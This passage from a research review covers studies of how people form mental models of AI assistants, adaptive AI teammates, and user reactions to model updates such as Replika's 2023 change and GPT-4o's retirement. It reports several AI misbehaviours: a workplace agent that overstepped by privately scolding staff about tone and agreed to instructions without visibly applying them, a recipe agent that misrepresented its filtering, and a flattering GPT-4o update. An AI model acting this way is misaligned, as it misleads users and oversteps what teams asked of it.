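Both groups' mental models improved significantly with practice, but the explanations had no significant effect on those models or on people's ratings of the conversations. People who heard the explanations spoke in longer sentences (5.61 words on average, compared with 4.80), often combining several requests. They may have learned how to use the agent without being able to say what it could do, which would be a benefit that the questionnaire would not measure.

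With two groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. The explanations were also sometimes misleading. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, the agent searched for carrots but could mention winter in its reply, as if it had filtered by season, which it couldn't do. The questionnaire included this ability, so the agent may have taught some people a wrong answer.

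People also found it hard to learn what the agent couldn't do. One participant asked it to read a recipe aloud, got no result, and couldn't tell whether the agent lacked the ability or had misheard.

Giving users more information can also lower their satisfaction or trust. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that showing people how an AI search assistant worked stabilised the mismatch with their expectations but made them less satisfied. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed how well the evidence supported each claim in an AI's answers. They reported less trust in the AI than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. So a warning that lowers users' reported trust may not make them check the AI's answers more.

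### Notices that the assistant has changed

A notice is useful only if users would otherwise miss the change. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice when a face-recognition model changes. In an online experiment, 252 people each did eight searches for other photographs of people from the American Civil War era. For each search, the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model. After each search, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

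Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They said the model was different in 57% of the cases where it had changed, but also in 62% of those where it hadn't. They did no better than this even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and they could see the number of results when they made the comparison. That number also varies from photo to photo, which may have made it a confusing clue.

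People who believed the model had changed behaved almost the same as those who didn't. They scrolled through about two more results, but spent no more time searching and compared no more photographs. If this also holds for people who learn of a change from a notice, the notice alone may have little effect on their behavior.

Participants identified 62.6% of the correct matches in their results with the new model, compared with 56.1% with the old one. Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out matches that the model never showed. In their own tests, the new model retrieved 76% of the correct matches and the old one retrieved 54%. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a rough estimate of the share of all correct matches that the person and model found together, which is 48% with the new model and 30% with the old one. The update may therefore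 have helped people a good deal, even though they couldn't detect it.

In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website learned that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. The notice didn't explain what had changed, and the users' explanations conflicted. Some thought the new model was faster, although both took the same time. The researchers didn't measure whether the users identified more people correctly.

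Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply telling users about an update helped restore their trust after a model failed. They also cite evidence that users often keep trusting a model after an update makes it worse. Restoring trust therefore helps only if the new version is good enough to justify it.

None of these studies gave all participants the same update, notified only some of them, and compared how well the two groups performed. Wang and Yin announced their update to all participants, so their experiment can't show how a notice affects performance either. Mohanty and colleagues describe the communication of updates as underexplored.

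The earlier illustration of an incompatible update suggests that the content of a notice could matter a great deal. The user who kept her old habits earned 0.2 cents per case. If she were told only that the AI had changed, and responded by checking every case, she would earn nothing at first but could learn the new error boundary without losing money on mistakes. If she were told exactly where the new errors were, she could earn 3.4 cents per case immediately.

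After a compatible update, the vague notice would do more harm. The user could safely have kept her old habits and earned 3.2 cents per case, but she would give that up while she checked everything. A provider that sends the same vague notice with every update could also teach users to ignore it. Researchers could test both kinds of notice by adding them to the Marvin game.

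## Experiments with AI teammates that adapt during a shared task

When an AI gives advice, the person can consider it and reject it. In a shared task, the AI also acts, often at the same moment as the person, so each has to predict what the other will do. For example, a driver merging into a lane has to predict whether the self-driving car beside her will slow down, and the car's software has to predict what she will do. They can collide even if each one's action would be sensible on its own.

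The problem gets harder when both partners adjust to each other. Researchers often study it with versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a kitchen where each cook can reach only half of the ingredients and the two can't talk. For example, the person might pick up a tomato for a tomato and carrot salad while the AI picks up an onion for a lettuce and onion salad. If both notice the mismatch and switch to the other's salad, the person ends up holding lettuce and the AI a carrot, which still don't go together.

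A simple calculation shows when this happens. Let a be the chance that the person switches recipe after a mismatch, and b the chance that the AI does. With two recipes, they match on the next attempt if exactly one of them switches:

> chance of a match = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

| | AI never switches | AI switches 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Obliging person (switches 90% of the time) | 90% | 18% |
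| Stubborn person (switches 10% of the time) | 10% | 82% |

An adaptive AI is a good partner for stubborn people, but obliging people would do much better with an AI that never adapted.

Real players also change how willing they are to switch, and Biswas and colleagues warn that the pair may then drift or go back and forth without settling. They cite a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated coordination game. Designers of adaptive teammates therefore have to assume something about how people adapt.

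### Leaving the adapting to the person

In the simplest design, the AI does its job and the person has to adapt to it. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested this design with 20 people, who had to cook and deliver onion soup with a software helper. Participants could take a bowl from a station for passing items, which meant coordinating with the helper, or get one from their own dispenser.

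Everyone played under two conditions. In the adaptive condition, participants had instructions to adapt to what the helper was doing, and they chose freely among the available moves. In the rigid condition, the helper followed a fixed plan, participants received a plan of their own, and the game highlighted their next move in red. "Adaptive" refers to the person adjusting to the helper, not to any learning by the helper.

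Only 6 of the 20 participants adapted by taking the bowl from the passing station, and 2 of those 6 finished the task. All 10 who kept to their own strategy and used the dispenser finished. Bhambri and colleagues do not account for the other four. Everyone in the rigid condition finished, taking 46 seconds on average, compared with 93 seconds in the adaptive condition.

Participants also found the adaptive condition more mentally demanding. They averaged 3.1 for the overall task on a scale where 1 meant "most in the adaptive case", 4 meant no difference and 7 meant "most in the rigid case". They were somewhat more frustrated about deciding what to do next (2.75 out of 5, compared with 2.20). But they rated their efficiency at completing the task as almost equal in the two conditions (3.95 on the 7-point scale), even though they had taken twice as long in one of them and several had failed.

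The result for the six adapters is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants chose whether to adapt, so those who took the bowl from the station may have differed from the rest in other ways. The kitchen also let people finish without the helper's bowl, whereas in Biswas and colleagues' kitchen anyone who ignored their partner would fail. The rigid condition removed nearly all planning, since a person who follows highlighted moves hardly needs to think about a partner. The study shows that working out a stranger's intentions during a short game is slow and tiring, but not what happens when the AI adapts.

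A predictable partner helps the AI as well. Bhambri and colleagues also trained software agents with simulated humans. The agents learned better when the simulated human always followed one strategy than when it picked one of three at the start of each episode.

### Teammates that make way

An AI can instead avoid interfering with the person. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built a game in which a person and an AI chase moving targets worth different numbers of points. A target disappears once either of them catches it, and a marker always shows the person which target each player is after.

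The researchers wrote five versions of the AI, which all planned up to three targets ahead but followed different rules about the person. Each of the 287 participants played with two versions and picked a favourite, once in a game with at most 5 targets on the screen and once in a game with at most 15, in either order. The percentages are how often people chose each version over the other one they had tried.

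| Version | Rule | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes no account of the person's target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing its next target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for low-value targets first | 67% | 44% |

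The Ignorant version caught the most points itself, while its human partners caught the fewest. With few targets, its teams still had the best score, closely followed by teams with Omit. With many targets, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but the difference was not reliable. People strongly disliked the Ignorant version even though its teams performed at or near the top.

People preferred versions of the AI whose score was close to their own, and minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Neither score by itself had a noteworthy effect on which version they chose. When targets were scarce, people also avoided versions that took targets they were already chasing.

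Predictability doesn't seem to explain these preferences. Ratings of the statement "I understood the bot's intentions" didn't differ between the versions, perhaps because the markers made every version's next move equally visible. When there were many targets, people tended to choose the version whose intentions they felt they understood better, but other ratings, such as how fun it was to play with, mattered more.

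All the versions except Ignorant adapted to each click the person made, but each followed one fixed rule throughout the game. A person could learn that rule once and rely on it for the rest of the game.

Omit is encouraging because it yielded to people while losing almost no points. It could do so because it had access to the exact target the person had chosen. Most assistants don't get such a clear signal. A programming agent, for instance, usually can't see which function its user is about to rewrite, and would have to guess.

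### Choosing a teammate's role

Another way to avoid guessing is to let the person decide, before the task begins, what the AI should do. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained Overcooked partners that allow this. During training, the AI received a bonus or penalty for certain jobs, such as putting onions in the pot or delivering dishes. The size of each bonus or penalty changed randomly between games, and the AI could see the current values. It therefore learned many ways of playing, and a person could later select one by setting each job to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

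The varied training helped even without the controls. In a first experiment, 59 people played with this AI, with its controls set to neutral, and with a standard AI that had trained only with copies of itself. Teams with the new AI delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. In the fifth, one cook did all the jobs that the rewards covered, so varying the rewards added little useful experience.

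The second experiment tested the effect of letting people control their partner's settings. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with one whose fixed settings they could see, and three with one whose fixed settings were hidden. The table shows how much higher the first two partners scored than the third on a 21-point scale, after accounting for the number of dishes delivered.

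| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings, fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Visible settings, chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing a partner's settings was enough to make it feel predictable, but people enjoyed the partner more and thought it more effective only when they had chosen the settings. In the final round, most people were likely to pick the controllable partner. The analysis compared ratings at equal scores, so it shows that people value control for its own sake, but not whether control improves the score.

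In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to choose settings that encouraged the AI to do one job and discouraged it from doing the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Participants could equally have been dividing the work, since someone who likes delivering dishes might leave the onions to the AI.

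Ratings fell when a partner seemed to depart from its visible settings, and ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if the person had chosen those settings. A person who picks "discourage" for deliveries has a definite expectation that the AI will avoid them, so the mismatch is clear if it carries a dish away.

These partners didn't adapt their settings to anyone during a round, so McDonald and Gonzalez tested user-directed customisation between rounds.

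### An agent trained for partners who also adapt

Biswas and colleagues tried to build a teammate that can cope when the person is adapting too. They trained it in three stages:

1. They wrote simple agents by hand, each of which always makes the same recipe.
2. They trained a second group of agents to work with the first. These learned to wait until their partner had shown which recipe it was making and then to join in. They committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of games.
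3. They trained the final agent, NestRL, with agents from the second group. Since these partners tend to wait, NestRL learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of games, and when it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to NestRL's recipe 84% of the time.

At each stage, the researchers froze the agents from the stage before, because two agents that learn together can develop habits that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand. Agents that learned together succeeded in every game with their original partner, but in only 18.75% of games with unfamiliar partners. Games with unfamiliar partners often failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe.

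Designers had trained earlier adaptive agents only with partners that never changed. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but five of these designs succeeded only 35% to 56% of the time with unfamiliar partners that adapted. Training the same five designs in stages raised this to between 68% and 92%. The original agents were much like a user with an outdated mental model, because their training had prepared them only for a partner that stayed the same.

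Going first works only if the partner can follow. In a second kitchen with six recipes, each simulated partner could make only two, and NestRL had to find out which. It learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the partner's reaction, which came after about 12 steps if the partner could use the ingredient and 29 if it couldn't. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for the agents with ordinary training. But it rarely recovered from a wrong first guess. It switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of those games and succeeded in only 21% of the games in which it switched.

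The researchers also tried an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1, with no special training for the game. Its success rate was slightly higher than NestRL's in the first kitchen (89% against 82%) but only 33% in the second, where it rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. Apparently, a capable general model can lead a partner who is able to follow, but needs several attempts to learn what a particular partner can do.

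Twenty-five people then played in the first kitchen. After a practice game and ten more with rule-based partners, each person played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, in rounds of five. PACE, the strongest of the earlier designs, also adjusts to its partner, but it had trained with partners that didn't change. The researchers varied the order of the two agents.

Teams with NestRL delivered the dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). Deliveries rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. People felt less rushed with NestRL (4.92 out of 7, compared with 6.64) and rated it as more adaptive (4.42 compared with 2.56). They also thought the team had been more successful, which in this case matched the results.

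This experiment gives the best evidence, among the shared-task experiments described here, that adaptation can help. The AI changed its behavior as it gained experience with a partner, and nobody had to request or approve the change. The person was also free to adapt, and the team got more done.

But both agents in the comparison were adaptive, and no condition had a partner that always made the same recipe. The experiment therefore shows only that one way of adapting beat another. Every participant could make every recipe, so a person willing to follow their partner might have done very well with one that didn't adapt, like the one in the first table. NestRL tended to commit early, which would have made it easy to follow in the same way and may account for part of its advantage. The improvement within a round could come from people learning NestRL's habits as well as from NestRL learning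 theirs.

The participants had little time to learn a partner's habits. Each round lasted at most 200 seconds, and according to the instructions, every round had a different partner, although each agent actually played two rounds.

### Partners with a fixed style

Two other studies varied how well an AI teammate's manner suited the person. Neither changed that manner once the work had begun.

The doctoral thesis *Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025) reports an experiment on what Bailey calls socially adaptive AI. Thirty-one people identified places from Google Earth images, with advice from an AI teammate and a supposedly human one. In this variation on a Wizard-of-Oz study, ChatGPT had produced both teammates' replies in advance. The participant made the final decision, so the task is closer to taking advice than to acting together.

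Before the experiment, participants said whether they preferred a teammate to be friendly or formal, and brief or detailed. The AI then used their preferred style, the opposite style or a randomly chosen one for all 40 images. It was right 90% of the time in half the blocks and 60% in the other half, while the "human" was right only 30% of the time.

| AI's style | Correct answers, 90% reliable AI | Correct answers, 60% reliable AI | Trust (0–100), 90% reliable AI | Trust (0–100), 60% reliable AI |
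|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 64% | 53% | 73.3 | 70.6 |
| Random | 67% | 51% | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Opposite | 55% | 46% | 64.2 | 60.7 |

People who got the opposite of the style they wanted trusted the AI less and tended to answer less accurately. The preferred style was no better than a random one. Designers might therefore gain more from avoiding a style that someone dislikes than from finding the perfect one.

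The accuracy result is uncertain because the overall difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.139). Also, everyone in the matched group preferred a friendly teammate, whereas most of the mismatched group preferred a formal one. People who prefer formality may trust an AI less, whatever its style.

Distrusting the AI lowered participants' accuracy in this task. Participants who always followed the more reliable AI would have been right about 90% of the time, far more often than any group was. When an adviser is this reliable, a style that puts people off can lower their accuracy even if the advice is just as good.

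*Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026) tested fit on a much larger scale and in a task that people and AI actually shared. Each of 1,258 participants worked with an AI based on GPT-4o for 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. Every ten seconds, the software gave the AI the option to act, for example by rewriting the text, changing the picture or sending a message. Both could edit the advertisement at the same time, but only the participant could submit it.

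The researchers measured five standard personality traits in each participant: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They instructed the AI to behave as if it had a high or low level of each trait, chosen at random. Other people then rated the 7,266 finished advertisements.

Three pairings clearly lowered the overall quality of the advertisements: extraverted people with a conscientious AI, conscientious people with an agreeable AI, and neurotic people with a conscientious AI. Conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious AI, but sharing a trait with the AI didn't help everyone. Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where advertisements that neurotic people made with a neurotic AI got more clicks than their rated quality would predict.

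Ju and Aral suggest that the bad pairings led the AI to carry out people's ideas without questioning them. Their evidence for this is weak. The agreeable AI pushed back in 0.3% of its messages to conscientious people, compared with 0.4% for the less agreeable version. The personality instructions also changed the AI's language by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' measures.

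Even so, random assignment makes it likely that the fit between person and AI affected the quality of the work. But the experiment can't show whether an AI that gradually developed the right personality for its user would have the same benefit, because that user would experience the change. Ju and Aral acknowledge that a single session can't show how a pairing works out with repeated use.

### Reading the partner's next move

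The six studies differ in what the person could predict, how long they had to learn it and who was adapting.

| Study | What could the person predict? | Time with each partner or setting | Who adapted during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | Little in the adaptive condition; their own moves were set out in the rigid one | One short game | The person, in the adaptive condition |
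| Mayer and colleagues | The AI's next target, but nobody explained its rule | One round at each target density | Both, the AI by a fixed rule |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | The AI's priorities, if its settings were visible | Three rounds in each of two kitchens | The person; the AI's settings stayed fixed |
| Biswas and colleagues | NestRL's recipe, if it committed first | Two rounds of five games | Both |
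| Bailey | The AI's style, which stayed the same | 40 images | The person |
| Ju and Aral | The AI's manner, once they had got to know it | 40 minutes | The person; the AI's personality stayed fixed |

An AI teammate can change what it does and still be easy to work with, even though people often want it to be predictable. Omit gave up a target whenever the person clicked on it, and NestRL usually showed its choice of recipe early enough for a partner to join in. In both cases, people could see the AI's next move in time to respond, which seems more important than whether the AI behaves the same way every time. By contrast, the hidden style adaptation in Brandt and Wang's chatbot gave people nothing to act on.

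None of these studies changed an AI teammate after people had spent weeks building habits with it. This gap is typical of the field. Wang and colleagues found that research on human-agent teams focuses on assigning roles and coordinating work, and has paid little attention to how teams improve in the long run. The Marvin experiment did change the AI after people had learned its weaknesses, but Marvin only gave advice. A sudden change could be more dangerous when the AI acts alongside a person, who may have no chance to reject a move before it takes effect. It could also be easier to notice, because the person can see the AI reach for the wrong ingredient.

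The studies also differ on whether people like the teammates that help them most. They did in Biswas and colleagues' kitchen but not in Mayer and colleagues' target game, probably because the cooks needed each other more. Neither cook could finish a salad alone, so an uncooperative partner both annoyed people and hurt the team's performance. In the target game, the Ignorant version could take a target from the person and still add its points to the team's total, so this annoyed people without lowering the team's score.

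Ju and Aral's participants had the added problem of not being able to see how good their work was. Some pairings clearly lowered the quality of the advertisements, but no single pairing reliably changed how people rated the teamwork. Unlike a cook, who sees at once that a salad hasn't reached the counter, someone making an advertisement may never learn that a different partner would have helped them make a better one.

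## What long-term use and product changes show

Most of the experiments above gave people minutes or hours with an AI, too little time to form the habits that a change could disrupt. Kim and Lim's two-month study, *Co-Performing Agent*, suggests ways to make the partnership between user and agent more resilient. This implies that a partnership can break down, but the study doesn't report a measured loss of performance.

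Evidence of damage has to come mainly from products people already rely on. Researchers can rarely control who gets a change to such a product, so they have mostly interviewed users or analysed their online posts.

### An agent that joins the team chat

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that often acted without being asked. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company had it in their group chats and shared documents. It summarised discussions, scheduled meetings, reported software bugs and commented on how people spoke to one another. Researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately including both supporters and critics. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less.

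Several participants were shocked when the agent sent private messages about someone's tone. In one case, it had taken a sarcastic joke seriously and objected to the language. One participant now felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid another complaint. Another had tried to encourage candid conversation in the team chat and thought the agent's presence undermined that effort.

A participant also speculated that their team had been using the chat less since the agent arrived. The researchers didn't measure chat use, but some people described moving conversations to places the agent couldn't see, for example to discuss hiring.

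Other people welcomed the same kind of message. When an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it sent a private reply saying it would prefer to get such feedback privately. The lead was impressed enough to share the reply, and a colleague thought such messages encouraged good behaviour. This fits expectancy violation theory, but it means a provider can't assume one style of intervention will suit a whole team.

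One participant noticed that when somebody asked for help in the chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, even though the agent wasn't helping. In a group, one person's wrong expectation can therefore leave someone else without help, even if that person hadn't misjudged the agent. This is again a single account, but it describes a loss of team performance as well as an unpleasant experience.

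People also struggled to tell when to trust the agent. It once found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried, but it also tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports and filled documents with mistaken corrections. Another participant pointed out that people are rarely so good at some things and so bad at others. Someone who judges the agent as they would a colleague will therefore generalise wrongly from its successes, as people did in Vafa and colleagues' research on language models.

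Adjusting the agent's behaviour didn't necessarily help, because the result was hard to see. One participant said that when they told it to respond less often, it cheerfully agreed but didn't indicate where or how it had stored the instruction. It could also be unclear what people had agreed to. Everyone had signed a consent form, and teams could limit whom the agent messaged privately, but one person didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. When an administrator chooses a setting during set-up, other team members may not feel they had a say.

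The developers kept revising the agent while teams were using it, and the interviews don't separate the effects of these revisions from those of using an unfamiliar agent. The company's employees were also unusually interested in new AI. The study provides much better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur in real work than of how often they occur or how much harm they do.

### Replika's update of February 2023

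In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted back now told users to change the subject. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

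For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the mood of each post and searched for words linked to mental health and refunds.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
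| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

From these figures, the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022, so the increase wasn't seasonal. Replika's users didn't react this way to every update, as the share fell slightly after a different one in June 2023. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They agreed that 65 expressed sadness, linked 60 to changes in the companion, and found that 40 described losing the companion altogether.

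The number of posts quadrupled, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. The totals could have been the same if the people behind the original 93 daily posts had carried on as before and upset users had added 281 posts a day, 42% of them negative. The figures show that many people were unhappy, but not how the typical user felt.

The evidence on mental health has the same weakness. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and some users were clearly in distress, since moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. But searching for phrases such as "I feel alone" isn't enough to diagnose anyone, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to post after the update.

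De Freitas has since extended this work to ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's update and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika's starting share is about half that in the earlier paper, so the size of the increase seems to depend on which posts the researchers include or how they classify them. Some users of each chatbot described it as gone or as having become someone else.

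Replika's users had also lost something they had paid for. Even a user who understood the new version perfectly would have lost it, so the update is a poor test of whether outdated mental models cause harm.

### What OpenAI changed and reversed

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, so a large number of people had time to get used to it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructs what happened to it, mostly from OpenAI's own announcements:

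- In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable.
- On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. After protests it restored the old model as an option for paying users.
- In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.
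- On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before the August launch, but this didn't prepare users to lose the old model. The Guardian reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove models that users depended on for their work. Users learn little from an announcement of a better version if it leaves out what will happen to the one they have.

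The September change also weakened the remedy OpenAI had offered in August. Users who selected GPT-4o could still get answers from a different model at the moments when a familiar tone might matter most to them.

### What users said about losing GPT-4o

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model, for instance as a friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6.3% that did both.

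The practical complaints most closely resemble the problem in the Marvin game. Users said they had learned GPT-4o's quirks, refined their prompts and built working routines around its answers. One person who ran a creative business called its disappearance without notice a huge blow. However, the posts don't include work from before and after the switch, so it's unclear whether people's work got worse or how long any decline lasted.

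Wu followed the same hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to analyse, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
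| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

No single reason dominated, so emotional attachment alone does not explain the protest. The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because a human coder who checked 200 posts agreed only moderately with the majority of five language models on several of the main reasons. Some categories also combine different complaints. "Style and quality", for example, could mean that GPT-5 gave worse answers or only that its answers sounded unfamiliar.

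Many users wanted more than access to the old model. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o, and in 12% they asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu analysed were mainly about moving to an alternative. The number of people who switched could still be large, because those who had happily moved to another assistant had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

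These samples are one-sided because people who preferred GPT-5 wouldn't normally have used the hashtag. A small number of people can also account for many posts. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, and the 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts.

Posts are an even worse way to detect harm that users don't notice, such as the clerk's wrongly booked invoices. An update could therefore do serious damage without any protest, and even a large protest wouldn't show that most people's work had become worse.

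### Do all new versions provoke a backlash?

A broader sample of posts suggests they don't. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI systems. They used language models to identify which AI each post mentioned and whether its author viewed that AI favourably, then compared equal periods before and after each release.

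| Release | Change in share of positive posts | Change in share of negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points |

After GPT-5's release, users complained much more about forced upgrades, missing features and declining performance. These complaints became less common after GPT-5.1, although some narrower complaints increased. Claude 4 was well received, but its release coincided with the general availability of the programming assistant Claude Code, so people may have been responding to a useful new product as much as to a better model.

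The biggest increase in negative posts followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The number of posts about DeepSeek that named a single model grew 19-fold, and many people were frustrated because they couldn't get the service to work. Old habits had little to do with the increase. A researcher who looked only at the change in sentiment could easily mistake complaints about an overloaded server for a reaction to violated expectations.

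GPT-4o, which users later fought to keep, also disappointed many people when it launched in May 2024. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any topic in the study. This was mainly because OpenAI had advertised the model with demonstrations of voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try.

### Separating the causes of complaint

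Users can complain about a change because it broke their expectations, they had become attached to the old version, the new version is worse, or they had no choice. One post may include several of these reasons. For instance, a user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said the new version struggled with reasoning and also wished the earlier model were still available. Researchers would need different evidence to identify each cause.

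| Cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Broken expectations | Experienced users do worse than new ones at first, and the difference shrinks as they relearn |
| Lost attachment | Users grieve for the old version even if the new one meets their practical needs equally well |
| Decline in quality | New users and tests on fixed tasks also find the new version worse |
| Loss of choice | Complaints fall if the same new version is optional |

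In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's successors were worse at offering emotional support. They sent identical scripted messages to three OpenAI models in 14 scenarios, ranging from loneliness to suicidal thoughts. They ran each scenario five times per model, and an automated system scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
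|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly, although users had often described the newer models as cold. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that was scored as unsafe. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken this change in the models' caution for a loss of empathy.

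The test doesn't quite establish that. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many protesters had used, and the scores were so high that differences between the models would be hard to detect. An AI judge may also give full marks to a sympathetic phrase that a person would find hollow. More importantly, a scripted conversation has no shared history, so the test only shows how the models respond to new users. If new users get equally good support from both versions, long-term users' complaints are more likely to come from attachment or broken expectations, which the result suggests but can't prove.

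Users who are attached to an AI companion can find even an improvement unwelcome. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their own companion. One group read that it would be much better at understanding language and staying on topic. They agreed that the new version was more capable, but expected to mourn the old one slightly more than people who read that nothing had changed (an average of 21 out of 100, compared with 14). A third group, who read that the companion could now talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them, expected to mourn more, with an average of 40. People may be more or less upset by a real update than they predicted.

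The clearest decline in quality was OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its assistant flatter users. An assistant that agrees too readily is less useful to people who want an honest opinion, even if they understand how it behaves. Earlier notice or better instructions wouldn't have fixed this, and OpenAI was right to withdraw the update. Complaints might not reliably reveal such a fault, since some people presumably enjoyed the flattery.

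A more recent correction concerned how often ChatGPT used people's names, which is somewhere between a fault and a matter of taste. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that people complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT used their names in nearly every answer. OpenAI told the model to do so less often. After GPT-6.2 appeared in late November, users reported that ChatGPT no longer used their names at all unless they asked. In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel said the company had "overcorrected" and was releasing a fix.

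Bleuel said OpenAI had given the previous model the same instruction. One possible explanation is that the newer model followed it more strictly, much as Claude Opus 4.7 took old prompts more literally than its predecessors. If so, OpenAI had the same problem as its users, since an instruction that suited one version had a different effect on the next. People also disagree about how often they want the assistant to use their name, so a visible setting might work better than another change applied to everyone.

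Loss of choice is hard to isolate because it usually occurs alongside the other causes. Lai found that posts explicitly describing a loss of choice were about twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (30.6% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The difference came entirely from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced", and people who write about being forced may naturally also write about rights. The finding suggests that removing the choice made people see the change as unfair, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted if the change had been optional.

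### Keeping old versions available

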